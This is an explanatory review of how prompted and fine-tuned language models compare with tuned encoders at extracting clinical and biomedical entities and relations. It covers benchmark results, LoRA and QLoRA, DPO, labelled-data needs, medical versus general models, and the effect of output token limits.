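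Some errors come from the names themselves. Chen, Hu and colleagues note that "AP2" can refer to a gene, a chemical or a cell line, and that long COVID has 763 different names. Context usually makes the meaning clear, and LLMs are good at using it.

### Long clinical phrases

A gene name is a few characters long, but a clinical finding can take up most of a sentence. Tsukiji and colleagues give the example "Anti-GAD antibody level was elevated at 3790.0 U/mL", which a doctor would record as a positive result for an antibody linked to type 1 diabetes. Marking "anti-GAD antibody" alone would lose the result. Tsukiji and colleagues call finding both short terms and such phrases "extended clinical concept recognition".

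Researchers tuned 17 models on case reports from the Japanese J-CaseMap database. Encoders learned to label tokens, while LLMs either did the same or learned to copy out the sentence with markers around each important phrase. The best model was JMedDeBERTa(s), a Japanese medical encoder with about 110 million parameters, which scored an F1 of 75.8 under a rule that gives partial credit. None of the LLMs, which had up to 70 billion parameters, beat the best encoders.

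Labelling tokens worked better than writing out marked text for long expressions, but worse for short terms. This may be because an LLM marking a long expression in its written answer has to place the closing marker many words after the opening one, whereas a token labeller makes a small decision for each token. Penalising broken-up phrases more heavily lowered the scores only moderately, so the models rarely split long phrases.

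The comparison has two limits. The researchers retrained all of the encoders' weights but, to save computing power, used low-rank adaptation for the LLMs. Most of the LLMs were built on Llama 2 or models of similar age, so newer ones might do better.

The reference labels are also uncertain. Two nurses marked each report independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The researchers did not keep the original versions, so nobody can calculate how often the nurses initially disagreed. Tsukiji and colleagues warn that some apparent errors may be acceptable alternatives. This is a greater concern for a ten-word phrase than for a drug name, because a long phrase has many more plausible starting and ending points.

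### How far newer models have closed the gap

Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, repeated the tests of Chen, Hu and colleagues with the same prompts and data. This makes it possible to calculate how much of GPT-4's shortfall GPT-5 made up:

share closed = (GPT-5 − GPT-4) ÷ (tuned model − GPT-4)

The table uses GPT-4's best prompt for each task. The last two tasks are relation extraction.

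| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Best tuned encoder | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (BC5CDR) | 83.3 | 88.6 | 95.0 | 45% |
| Diseases (NCBI) | 63.9 | 69.1 | 90.9 | 19% |
| Chemical–protein relations | 37.6 | 61.6 | 73.4 | 67% |
| Drug–drug interactions | 33.1 | 78.6 | 79.2 | 99% |

GPT-5 improved much more at extracting relations than at recognising names. In the relation tasks, the entities are already marked, so a model only has to interpret the link between them, whereas in the NER tasks it has to find the exact words, and better reasoning seems to help less with that. Similarly, the older OpenBioLLM's F1 more than doubled once it had the correct spans. Boundaries are only part of the explanation, though, because GPT-5 was still 12 points behind on chemical–protein relations.

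The chemical score was highest without any examples and fell to 87.4 with five. Chemical names have fairly clear boundaries, so examples add little, whereas disease names depend more on the annotators' choices.

Faults in the reference labels may account for part of the remaining gap. In a later version of the study, *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked experts to review answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong. They found outdated standards, ambiguous labels and mistakes in the answer keys. The examples came from medical question answering, so the rate of such faults in NER corpora is unknown.

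In the test by Cao and colleagues, which included models from 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest F1, at 80.0, and Claude Opus 4.7 had higher precision but lower recall. The F1 score cannot be compared directly with GPT-5's 88.6 or 69.1, because it pools chemicals, diseases and genes with the harder categories of JNLPBA, a corpus with the same five types as GENIA. The scoring also did not penalise differences in capital letters, punctuation or position. Even so, prompted models still made many errors by the corpora's standards. The prompts listed the permitted types but left out the annotation guidelines, which may have lowered the scores.

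Cao and colleagues also used labelled data to train a small conventional classifier that predicts whether an entity proposed by the eight LLMs is correct, based mainly on which models proposed it and on features such as its length. Accepting only entities that all eight models proposed gave a precision of 95.2% on the test documents but found 11.6% of the entities. The classifier found 52.3% at a similar precision of 93.9%. It could not recover the 11.7% of entities that none of the models had proposed.

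## What does tuning a model on the extraction task change?

Task-specific tuning teaches a model the annotators' conventions. In a comparison on clinical notes, tuned LLaMA models beat a tuned encoder by 1 F1 point where labelled notes were plentiful, and by 7 points on notes from a source that neither had trained on. The first few labelled examples bring the largest gains, and later ones add less and less. Tuning matters less when the prompt marks the entities and the model only has to classify the link between them. On one such task, OpenAI's o1, with one example in its prompt, matched the best tuned systems.

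### One training step

Each training example pairs a prompt with a target. Hu and colleagues' prompt contains a description of the task, a definition of each entity type and one sentence from a note. The target is the same sentence with markers around each entity. For "She started lisinopril 10 mg daily for hypertension and developed a dry cough but no fever", the target marks "lisinopril" as a drug and "hypertension", "dry cough" and "fever" as problems. Relations need a second prompt, which gives the sentence with only "fever" marked, and its target marks "no" as the negation.

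During training the model reads the prompt and the target up to some point, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss, called cross-entropy, measures how little probability it gave to the right ones:

L = −(1/T) Σₜ ln P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target and T is the target's length. After "developed a", the next target token is the marker that opens a problem. A model that tends to mark only "cough" might give that marker a probability of 0.2 and the word "dry" 0.7. The step then adds −ln 0.2 = 1.61 to the sum. If training raises the marker's probability to 0.9, the step adds 0.11. Whether the model includes "dry" therefore depends on the probability of one token, and similar choices occur in thousands of training sentences. Encoders train with the same loss over tags. In the earlier example, the probability of 0.85 for I-PROB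 on "cough" adds 0.16 to the sum.

The training program then works out how the loss would change with each trainable weight w, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets how far each update moves the model's weights. Hu and colleagues used a rate of 0.0002 for their LLMs, which they trained on four examples at a time for two passes through the data. They trained their encoder for 20 passes.

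### Low-rank adaptation

Updating every weight of a model with billions of parameters takes a great deal of memory. A Microsoft team, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation as a cheaper method. It freezes a layer's original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

h = W₀x + (α/r) BAx

The vector x is the layer's input and h is its output. If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. Training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of 16,777,216, or 0.8% as many.

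The factor α/r scales the change. The clinical-notes study used α = 64 and r = 16, a factor of 4. B starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original. After training, software can permanently add the scaled product to W₀, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the original. It can instead store the small matrices separately. The Microsoft team calculated that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 GB this way, compared with 35 TB for 100 full copies.

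*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) cut the memory further by storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the method divides the weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale and concentrates the 16 values near zero, where weights are most common. When a layer computes its output, the software converts that layer's weights back to 16 bits. A and B, the only weights that change, stay in 16 bits throughout. Tuning a 65-billion-parameter model this way took under 48 GB of memory, compared with more than 780 GB for ordinary 16-bit tuning. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took up about 5 GB and the trainable ones 26 MB.

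Neither shortcut seems to reduce extraction accuracy much. In the PICO tests by Hao and colleagues, QLoRA and LoRA had average F1 scores within half a point of each other on span extraction. *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* compares low-rank adaptation with full tuning for two sizes of GatorTron, an encoder pretrained on clinical text. The scores below are average exact-match F1 for entities across five clinical datasets.

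| Encoder | Full tuning | Low-rank adaptation | GPU hours, full | GPU hours, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, 345 million parameters | 87.7 | 86.5 | 8 | 2 |
| GatorTron, 9 billion parameters | 88.1 | 89.5 | 48 | 6 |

Full tuning worked better for the small model, and low-rank adaptation worked better for the large one. However, the low-rank versions also answered a question about each entity type ("find the drug events") instead of tagging tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tuning method.

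### Tuned LLaMA models and BERT on clinical notes

Hu and colleagues, at Houston and Yale, published the comparison as a preprint in 2024, and the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published it in 2026. Five annotators labelled 1,588 notes from four sources:

| Source | Training notes | Test notes |
|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians, a group of clinics in Texas | 1,292 | 50 |
| MTSamples, a public set of sample medical reports | 96 | 50 |
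| MIMIC-III, intensive-care records | 25 | 25 |
| i2b2, from an earlier competition | 0 | 50 |

They tuned LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with QLoRA. The comparison models, which they called BERT, were BioClinicalBERT for entities and BiomedBERT for relations. Unlike the general-purpose LLMs, both encoders had already been pretrained on medical text. The table gives exact-match F1.

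| Task and model | UT Physicians | MTSamples | MIMIC-III | i2b2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities, LLaMA-3 70B | 93.2 | 87.6 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| Entities, LLaMA-3 8B | 92.9 | 86.9 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Entities, BERT | 92.1 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| Relations, LLaMA-3 70B | 93.7 | 79.5 | 85.8 | 74.4 |
| Relations, LLaMA-3 8B | 93.6 | 78.7 | 85.9 | 73.9 |
| Relations, BERT | 89.8 | 67.0 | 80.8 | 70.3 |

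With more than a thousand training notes from the same clinics, the largest LLM led BERT by only 1.1 points on entity extraction. Its lead grew to more than 4 points on the two sources with few training notes and to 7.4 on i2b2. However, some i2b2 notes come from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which also supplied the MIMIC-III records, so i2b2 is not completely new to the models.

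About half of LLaMA-3 70B's lead over BERT on i2b2 comes from differences in span boundaries. The lead shrinks from 7.4 points to 3.6 under relaxed matching, because BERT often found the right entity but marked its boundaries incorrectly. Hu and colleagues write in their error analysis that BERT made fewer boundary errors than the LLMs, but BERT gained more than LLaMA-3 70B from relaxed matching on all four sources, which suggests that BERT made more.

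BERT found slightly more of the true relations in i2b2 than LLaMA-3 70B (recall of 76.6 against 72.7), but more than a third of the relations it reported were wrong (low precision). BERT judges candidate pairs of entities one at a time, and each pair is another chance to report a relation that doesn't exist.

All of the LLMs' leads passed the team's significance test. But the test compared 1,000 resampled scores for each model, and with that many resamples even a trivial difference passes, so the result is weak evidence for the 1-point lead. Errors in the reference labels may matter as much. The researchers checked 40 sentences from each source by hand and found an annotation error rate of 7.5%, in places where the models had marked entities that the annotators had missed. During their training, the other annotators had agreed with the supervising annotator at F1 scores of only 75 to 83.

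Hu and colleagues found that BERT processed notes 5 to 28 times faster than the LLaMA-3 models. BERT took about 5 minutes for the 175 test notes, LLaMA-3 8B took 26 minutes, and LLaMA-3 70B took 2 hours and 12 minutes with two graphics processors (GPUs) instead of one. At these rates, a million notes would take about 20 days with BERT, 103 days with LLaMA-3 8B and 17 months with LLaMA-3 70B. However, BERT took longer to train than LLaMA-3 8B, 97 GPU hours compared with 39, because it went through the data ten times as often.

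They recommend an encoder for hospitals with plenty of labelled notes and an LLM for hospitals with few. Their study design supports the first recommendation better than the second, because they did not test any LLM with a prompt alone.

### Psychiatric discharge summaries

*Two-Stage Extraction of Clinical Course Information From Psychiatric Discharge Summaries* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after tuning, using 500 mostly English summaries from a hospital in Taiwan, with 12,947 sentences in total. Models had to decide whether each sentence described a symptom or episode, a hospital stay, a remission or none of these, and extract any time expression. The team tuned four open LLMs with low-rank adaptation (r = 8, α = 16) on nine tenths of the summaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times so that each summary was used for testing once.

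Before tuning, OpenBioLLM and MentaLLaMA, which are adapted for medicine and mental health respectively, both did poorly. They gained the most from tuning and ended up matching the general-purpose LLaMA 3.1.

| Tuned model | Symptom or episode, F1 | Hospital stay, F1 | Remission, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 92.5 | 94.4 | 86.7 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 88.0 | 92.0 | 79.0 |
| MentaLLaMA (medical) | 87.5 | 90.5 | 77.3 |
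| OpenBioLLM (medical) | 87.2 | 92.0 | 77.9 |
| BioClinicalBERT (medical encoder) | 86.4 | 91.0 | 75.5 |

Apart from Mistral, the models are within 4 points of each other in every column, and the encoder is close behind the LLMs. The team does not explain Mistral's lead.

Scores were high on sentences but lower on whole records. From each summary, a second tuned model had to work out when the illness began, how many episodes and psychiatric admissions there had been, and when the latest admission was. With Mistral in both stages, it gave the right onset time for 77.2% of patients, compared with 64.8% for a version that read the whole summary at once. It gave the right number of episodes for 62.4% and sometimes counted every episode as an admission.

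The team also replaced the first model's sentence labels with the human annotators' labels, expecting the second stage to improve, but Mistral's accuracy on onset fell to 70.2%. One likely reason is that the second model had been trained on the first model's output, so the perfect labels differed from its training data. Better extraction in the first stage would not necessarily give a better record.

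### Preference optimisation

Ordinary supervised tuning shows a model only correct answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which usually follows it, also shows wrong ones. Each example has a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and the loss is

L = −ln σ(β[(ln P(y⁺) − ln P₀(y⁺)) − (ln P(y⁻) − ln P₀(y⁻))])

P is the model in training, P₀ is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start P equals P₀, so the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. If β is 0.5 and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, the term inside σ is 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. For the lisinopril sentence, the rejected answer could be a list that includes "fatigue", which the note does not mention.

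*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. None of its tasks required marking spans. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

| Task | Measure | Untuned | Supervised tuning | Supervised tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a urinary tract infection | F1 | 63 | 98 | 95 |
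| Decide who should answer a patient's message | F1 | 55 | 58 | 74 |
| Decide whether the message is urgent | F1 | 81 | 79 | 91 |
| Answer exam questions in free text | Accuracy, % | 7 | 28 | 36 |
| Summarise a discharge note | Rating out of 5 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |

The first task is the closest to extraction because it has a strict rule that a passage counts as an infection only if it describes both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. Supervised tuning on 300 examples almost solved this task, and DPO added nothing. However, the passages were unusually uniform because GPT-4 wrote them and doctors then edited them. DPO helped most on tasks whose criteria were harder to put into words, such as deciding who should answer a message.

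The gain on summaries is less convincing. GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results, so a model could score higher by imitating GPT-4's style without being more useful. Mistral did slightly worse on urgency after both stages of tuning than before. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as supervised tuning.

Savage and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that supervised tuning strengthens simple word associations, while contrasting good and bad answers lets a model recognise more complex patterns. Wrong answers could in principle also help with boundaries, as they did slightly in Lv and colleagues' experiment with shifted entities.

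### How many labelled notes tuning needs

The clearest learning curve comes from *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction*. The study tuned models on three clinical datasets and then gave them increasing numbers of labelled samples from a fourth, with each dataset taking a turn as the fourth. The best model was GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further pretraining on clinical text. The table gives its exact-match F1 averaged over the four datasets. The last row gives the scores after ordinary tuning on all of each dataset's training data.

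| Labelled samples from the new dataset | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 68.2 |
| 10 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
| 20 | 78.1 | 76.9 |
| All training data | 90.1 | 89.8 |

Five samples more than doubled the score, probably because they were enough to show which categories the dataset uses and how to format the answer. The next 15 added about 5 points on entities, and the remaining 12 points needed far more data. With about 20% of the training data, the models came within half a point of the full result. The n2c2 medication notes have 303 training summaries with an average of 166 marked entities each, so 20% would be about 60 summaries and 10,000 entities.

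These models had already been trained on the three other datasets. Without that training, GatorTronLlama's F1 on entities was 10 to 13 points lower with 5 to 20 samples, and close to zero with none. A hospital that starts from a model without such training will therefore probably need more samples to reach the same F1.

Hu and colleagues ran a harder test by training an LLM and BERT on only the 25 MIMIC-III notes. These notes are long and contain 6,124 main entities, so the training set is larger than the number of notes suggests. On other MIMIC-III notes, the LLM had an F1 of 81.9 for entities and BERT 81.8. BERT had scored 81.0 after training on all 1,413 notes, so the notes from other sources had not helped it. The LLM kept a clear lead on relations, at 82.7 against 75.4. It is unclear which LLM this was, because it is labeled LLaMA-2 7B in the table's rows but LLaMA-3 70B in the caption.

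On the unseen i2b2 notes, the extra 1,388 training notes, which came from other places, raised BERT's F1 for entities from 78.3 to 79.8. The LLM gained much more, rising from 79.3 to 84.6 with LLaMA-2 7B and to 87.2 with LLaMA-3 70B.

Other learning curves also flatten early, though on different kinds of text. *Inference Gap in Domain Expertise and Machine Intelligence in Named Entity Recognition* (Dey, Powell and colleagues, 2025) trained encoders to mark the medical and social consequences of opioid use in Reddit posts. The best encoder, DeBERTa-large, had an F1 of 61 with partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 44 for GPT-4o with three examples. Its score levelled off at about half of the training data, or roughly 500 posts. That plateau is well below human performance, so more labels of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. But the 95% interval for the final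 score runs from 43 to 62, so a gain of several points could have gone undetected.

Researchers who have few human labels can use an LLM to produce more. *Scaling Performance and Low-Resource Annotation with Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2026) tested this on texts about artificial intelligence and literature. An LLM labelled 2,000 texts with 0 to 300 human-labelled examples in its prompt, and a BERT-based model was then trained on the LLM's labels. The BERT-based model improved steeply up to 75 to 100 human examples and very little after that. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Knowledge-free Weak Supervision* describes a similar method for clinical notes. It first tunes Llama 2 13B on the few human-labelled notes, then trains BERT on Llama's labels and finally on the human ones.

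The saving in staff time can be large. Dey and colleagues cite an estimate that an expert takes 10 to 30 seconds to label the entities in one sentence. At that rate, labelling the 12,947 psychiatric sentences would take one person 36 to 108 hours, and two people labelled them independently. Computing takes less time. According to *Advancing entity recognition in biomedicine via instruction tuning of large language models*, tuning LLaMA 7B on about 22,000 examples took 33 minutes on four large GPUs, and the tuned model performed on par with PubMedBERT on biomedical papers.

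### When a prompt does as well as tuning

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction*, Creangă, Marchitan and Dinu (2025) found a case in which tuning hardly mattered. They posted the preprint in September 2026, but the models they tested date from early 2025 or before. The texts are abstracts about links between SNPs (single-letter differences in DNA) and traits or diseases. A model receives a sentence, one SNP and one trait, and decides whether the sentence states a link (positive), denies one (negative) or leaves the question open (neutral). The F1 scores are macro-averaged.

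| Model | Set-up | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | One example | 89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | Tuned | 87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | One example | 86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 examples | 79 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tuned | 78 |
| ModernBERT (encoder) | Tuned | 63 |
| DeBERTa v3 (encoder) | Tuned | 56 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1 point lower when tuned than when given examples in its prompt, but a difference that small on a small corpus is no evidence that tuning does harm. The tuning set was also small, with 50 sentences for each of the three answers.

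The encoders' scores are misleadingly low. Creangă and colleagues list earlier results on the same task, in which DeBERTa v3 reached 85 and a BioBERT model with an added recurrent layer reached 88. In their own experiments, they trained only each encoder's last layer and a small classifier, which may explain the difference. Their earlier tuned Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 89. o1 therefore matched the best tuned systems without any tuning, which is still notable for a model that saw one example.

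Classifying a stated relation is easier than marking a span. The SNP task has three possible answers, each defined in a line of the prompt, whereas a 30-token sentence has 30 × 31 ÷ 2 = 465 possible spans, or 1,860 combinations of span and type if there are four entity types. Classification also doesn't require a model to mark boundaries, so it can't lose points for getting them slightly wrong.

A second task on the same corpus shows that relations can also depend on convention. Models had to grade each positive link as weak, moderate or strong. With one example, o1 scored 38 and Gemini 2.0 Pro 34, both below the 45 of an older system that represented a sentence only by the words in it. Tuning raised Gemini 2.0 Pro to 60. Any reader can see that a sentence reports a link, but the annotators chose where to draw the line between "moderate" and "strong", and a single example cannot convey that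 choice.

Other results fit this account. GPT-5's gains over GPT-4 were much larger on relations than on disease names. Chen (2026) found that several LLMs matched human accuracy on yes/no items from notes about interstitial lung disease (conditions that scar or inflame the lungs) but did less well on items with more than two options.

Tuning still helps smaller models, even on relations. *BioTriplex* reports that LLaMA 3.1 was better at extracting links between genes and diseases from BioRED, another corpus of abstracts, after tuning than with a prompt alone, with or without examples. The tuned model's F1 was 76, compared with 71 for the best earlier system. "Relation extraction" also covers tasks of very different difficulty. In the clinical-notes study by Hu and colleagues, the LLMs had to find the dose or negation as well as link it to its drug or problem, so their relation scores depend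 on the same boundary decisions as their entity scores.

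## Does general medical training improve extraction?

General medical training has a small and inconsistent effect on extraction. In a Japanese study from 2026, three medical LLMs scored within 0.01 F1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) of comparable general-purpose models after the researchers tuned all six on the extraction task. Without that tuning, one medical model was slightly ahead of its counterpart and another was far behind. The clearest gains from medical training are on question-answering tests, and at least one model that improved on those tests got worse at extraction.

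### Vocabulary and labelling rules

Clinicians' shorthand is a good reason to expect medical training to improve extraction. For example, a note might read "Pt with hx of MI, c/o SOB, no CP", meaning that a patient with a history of myocardial infarction (a heart attack) complains of shortness of breath but has no chest pain. "MI" can also stand for mitral insufficiency, a leaking heart valve, and "CP" for cerebral palsy. A model trained on many hospital notes should be better at choosing the right meaning.

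But newer general-purpose models were also trained on a great deal of medical text and may recognise most of these abbreviations. Medical training also does not teach a model a dataset's labelling rules, such as whether to include "hx of" in the span.

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, tested the vocabulary argument on terms from health-record notes but did not test extraction. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version further tuned on medical data. In choosing a term's definition from five options, the general model was right 76.1% of the time and the medical model 74.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. In deciding whether a word was specialist jargon in its context, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical model 53.1%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

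On the second task, the medical model was wrong and the general model right in 368 cases. In 367 of them, the medical model had labeled an ordinary word as jargon. A similar tendency would produce false positives in an extraction task. The medical model was also overconfident.

In *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) compared the word probabilities of Me-LLaMA 13B, a medical model, with those of Llama 2 13B, the general model it was built from, on treatment plans after surgery. Medical training raised the probability of words typical of clinical decisions and note-writing but hardly changed the probability of diagnoses and other core medical terms. Even a general model from 2023 apparently gave medical terms much the same probabilities as its medically trained version.

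### The Japanese study of 113 categories

Han and colleagues compared two tuned encoders and nine open LLMs on iCorpus, a collection of published Japanese case reports about intractable diseases. Its 113 entity categories separate findings in the patient ("state-patient") from findings in other people ("state-others"), and further labels mark whether a finding was present, absent or suspected. The 433 test sentences come from 36 documents and have about 30 entities each.

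The researchers tuned each model three times with different random seeds. The table gives average F1 with relaxed matching, except in the last column, which uses exact matching. The token limits cap the length of an LLM's answer.

| Model | Training | Zero-shot | Tuned, 900-token limit | Tuned, larger limit | Tuned, larger limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 0.273 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.880 |
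| Med42 70B | Medical | 0.136 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.876 |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 0.337 | 0.830 | 0.908 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 0.319 | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.871 |
| SIP-jmed 13B | Medical | 0.025 | 0.822 | 0.899 | 0.859 |
| Qwen3 30B | General | 0.235 | 0.817 | 0.894 | 0.852 |
| LLM-jp-4 32B | General | 0.150 | 0.820 | 0.890 | 0.847 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B | General | 0.038 | 0.819 | 0.882 | 0.840 |
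| LLM-jp-3.1 1.8B | General | 0.017 | 0.781 | 0.833 | 0.780 |
| NICT-BERT (encoder) | General | – | – | 0.841 | 0.803 |
| UTH-BERT (encoder) | Medical | – | – | 0.836 | 0.764 |

MedGemma had the best zero-shot score, but that score was less than half of either encoder's. The model returned about 18 items per sentence, 45% of them correct, and found only 27% of the reference entities. The prompt listed the permitted labels by name, including "item", "info" and "state-others", but gave no definitions or examples, so it was unclear what many of the labels covered. Two other open models, Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 120B, had the same difficulty and scored 0.300 and 0.265.

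With tuning and a long enough output limit, the eight larger LLMs beat both encoders by 0.04 to 0.08, but the 1.8-billion-parameter model did not. Many of the remaining errors concern labelling rules. For example, the annotators marked the Japanese term for the superficial layer of the dermis as one piece of tissue, while the tuned Med42 marked "dermis" as tissue and "superficial layer" as a spatial concept. Med42 also identified 92% of the findings that belonged to the patient but only 41% of those labelled as belonging to others.

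### Medical and general models in pairs

Three of the medical LLMs had a general-purpose counterpart of the same size. The table shows each medical model's F1 minus its counterpart's, with relaxed matching and the same output limit for both.

| Pair | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, enforced JSON | Tuned, 900 tokens | Tuned, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma − Gemma 3 | +0.018 | +0.015 | 0.000 | +0.001 |
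| Med42 − Llama 3.3 | −0.137 | −0.127 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| SIP-jmed − LLM-jp-3.1 | −0.013 | −0.020 | +0.002 | +0.007 |

MedGemma's zero-shot lead over Gemma was larger under exact matching, at 0.052, so it was also better at choosing boundaries. Tuning removed this advantage, with differences of −0.010, +0.006 and +0.007 across the three training runs. The 95% interval was entirely below zero in the first run and entirely above zero in the second. These intervals account for the choice of test documents but not for randomness in training, so a team that trained each model only once could have reported a significant result in either direction.

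Med42's large zero-shot deficit is harder to explain. The model is based on Llama 3, and Han and colleagues compared it with the later Llama 3.3, so the gap reflects the age of the base model as well as the medical training. Forcing Med42 to use only permitted labels raised its F1 by 0.007, so its many invalid labels explain little of the gap. Tuning closed almost all of the gap, which shows that Med42 could still learn the task.

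SIP-jmed is the only medical model with a consistent lead after tuning, at 0.007 or 0.008 in every run. The first table shows a larger lead, 0.899 against 0.882, because SIP-jmed could write up to 4,096 tokens and LLM-jp-3.1 only 2,600. With the same 2,600-token limit, SIP-jmed scored about 0.890, so more than half of the lead in that table came from the longer limit.

The two encoders form a fourth pair: UTH-BERT, pretrained on Japanese clinical records, and NICT-BERT, pretrained on Japanese Wikipedia. NICT-BERT scored slightly higher under relaxed matching and clearly higher under exact matching (0.803 against 0.764). The encoders also split text into tokens differently, so the gap does not show that clinical pretraining made extraction worse.

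Older comparisons of tuned models are equally mixed. AlpaCare did better than Llama 2 on trial abstracts, PMC LLaMA did worse than Llama 2 on disease names, and OpenBioLLM did about as well as Llama 3.1 on psychiatric summaries.

Han and colleagues caution that three pairs cannot isolate the effect of medical training. Published case reports are also tidier than routine hospital notes, where knowledge of abbreviations might matter more.

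### Output limits and enforced JSON

The tuned LLMs did worse than both encoders at a limit of 900 tokens but better at the larger limits. The ranking therefore depended on the token limit, which is unrelated to what the models had learned.

The cause was long entity lists, because an LLM has to write a label, the extracted text and the JSON punctuation for each entity. Between 79 and 87 of the 433 sentences reached the limit, depending on the model, and those sentences held about half of all the entities. For Llama 3.3, they averaged 79 reference entities each, and the model found 58% of them with a precision of 91%. It therefore listed about 50 items per sentence (0.58 × 79 ÷ 0.91) before the software cut it off, using 18 tokens per item. A complete list of 79 would have needed about 1,400 tokens.

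Llama 3.3 found 93% of the entities in the other sentences. Precision was similar in both groups, which would be expected if the answers were accurate but incomplete. Any extra difficulty of sentences with many entities probably explains little of the gap, because UTH-BERT, which doesn't write a list, found 80% of the entities in nearly the same group of long sentences and 85% in the rest.

Han and colleagues then ran one tuned version of each model at several limits. The results for Llama 3.3 were:

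| Output limit (tokens) | Sentences cut off | Relaxed F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 173 | 0.711 |
| 900 | 86 | 0.826 |
| 1,024 | 65 | 0.846 |
| 2,048 | 11 | 0.894 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 0.911 |

Raising the output limit from 900 tokens to the larger limit increased F1 by 0.052 to 0.085 across the nine models, at least seven times the largest difference between a tuned medical model and its counterpart. Comparisons of medical and general models are therefore hard to trust without the output limit and the number of answers that reached it.

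Enforcing valid JSON barely changed most models' zero-shot scores, but it lowered the scores of the two models that write out their reasoning before answering. LLM-jp-4 fell from 0.150 to zero because the schema applied to its reasoning as well as its answer. It scored 0.172 in a two-step version that let it reason freely and enforced JSON only on the answer. SIP-jmed fell from 0.025 to 0.016 and rose to 0.048 in the two-step version. These gains are hard to attribute to the schema because the two-step version allowed 900 extra tokens. Both models still scored well below MedGemma's 0.337.

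### BRIDGE and its leaderboard

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tests more medical models on extraction, and on more kinds of text. It covers 95 LLMs and 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations. The tasks include extraction, classification, coding, question answering and summarisation. The overall score, from 0 to 100, averages different measures across all the tasks. The study has since appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, according to Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*.

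Most medical models did no better than general ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.0 without examples, and UltraMedical, the medical version Keng and Sun tested, scored 20.2. MedGemma 27B scored 40.8 and Gemma 3 scored 39.9, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The project's public leaderboard, *BRIDGE* (2025), from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, covered 107 models by April 2026 and gives a score for every task, so extraction can be separated from the rest. For three pairs of models, the table shows the medical model's zero-shot score minus the general model's. The second row averages 42 tasks, most of which ask a model to list items found in a text, sometimes with standard codes.

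| Tasks | MedGemma 27B − Gemma 3 27B | HuatuoGPT-o1 72B − Qwen2.5 72B | Baichuan-M2 32B − Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87 tasks | +0.9 | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| 42 extraction and coding tasks | +0.1 | −0.5 | −4.9 |
| Adverse drug effects in case reports | +12.5 | +2.1 | −21.8 |
| Problems, tests and treatments in hospital notes (n2c2 2010) | −2.0 | +1.5 | −6.5 |
| Medicines and adverse events in discharge summaries (n2c2 2018) | −1.0 | +1.0 | −6.2 |
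| iCorpus | +3.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

MedGemma was ahead of Gemma 3 on 21 of the 42 tasks, behind on 20 and level on one. More than half of its overall lead comes from two tasks that ask whether a patient will die, where it was 18 and 27 points ahead. It scored 72.6 against Gemma 3's 60.0 at extracting adverse drug effects from case reports, but Qwen2.5 72B scored 71.8 without special medical training. On iCorpus, MedGemma led Gemma 3 as it did in the Japanese study, though the two projects may have scored the task differently.

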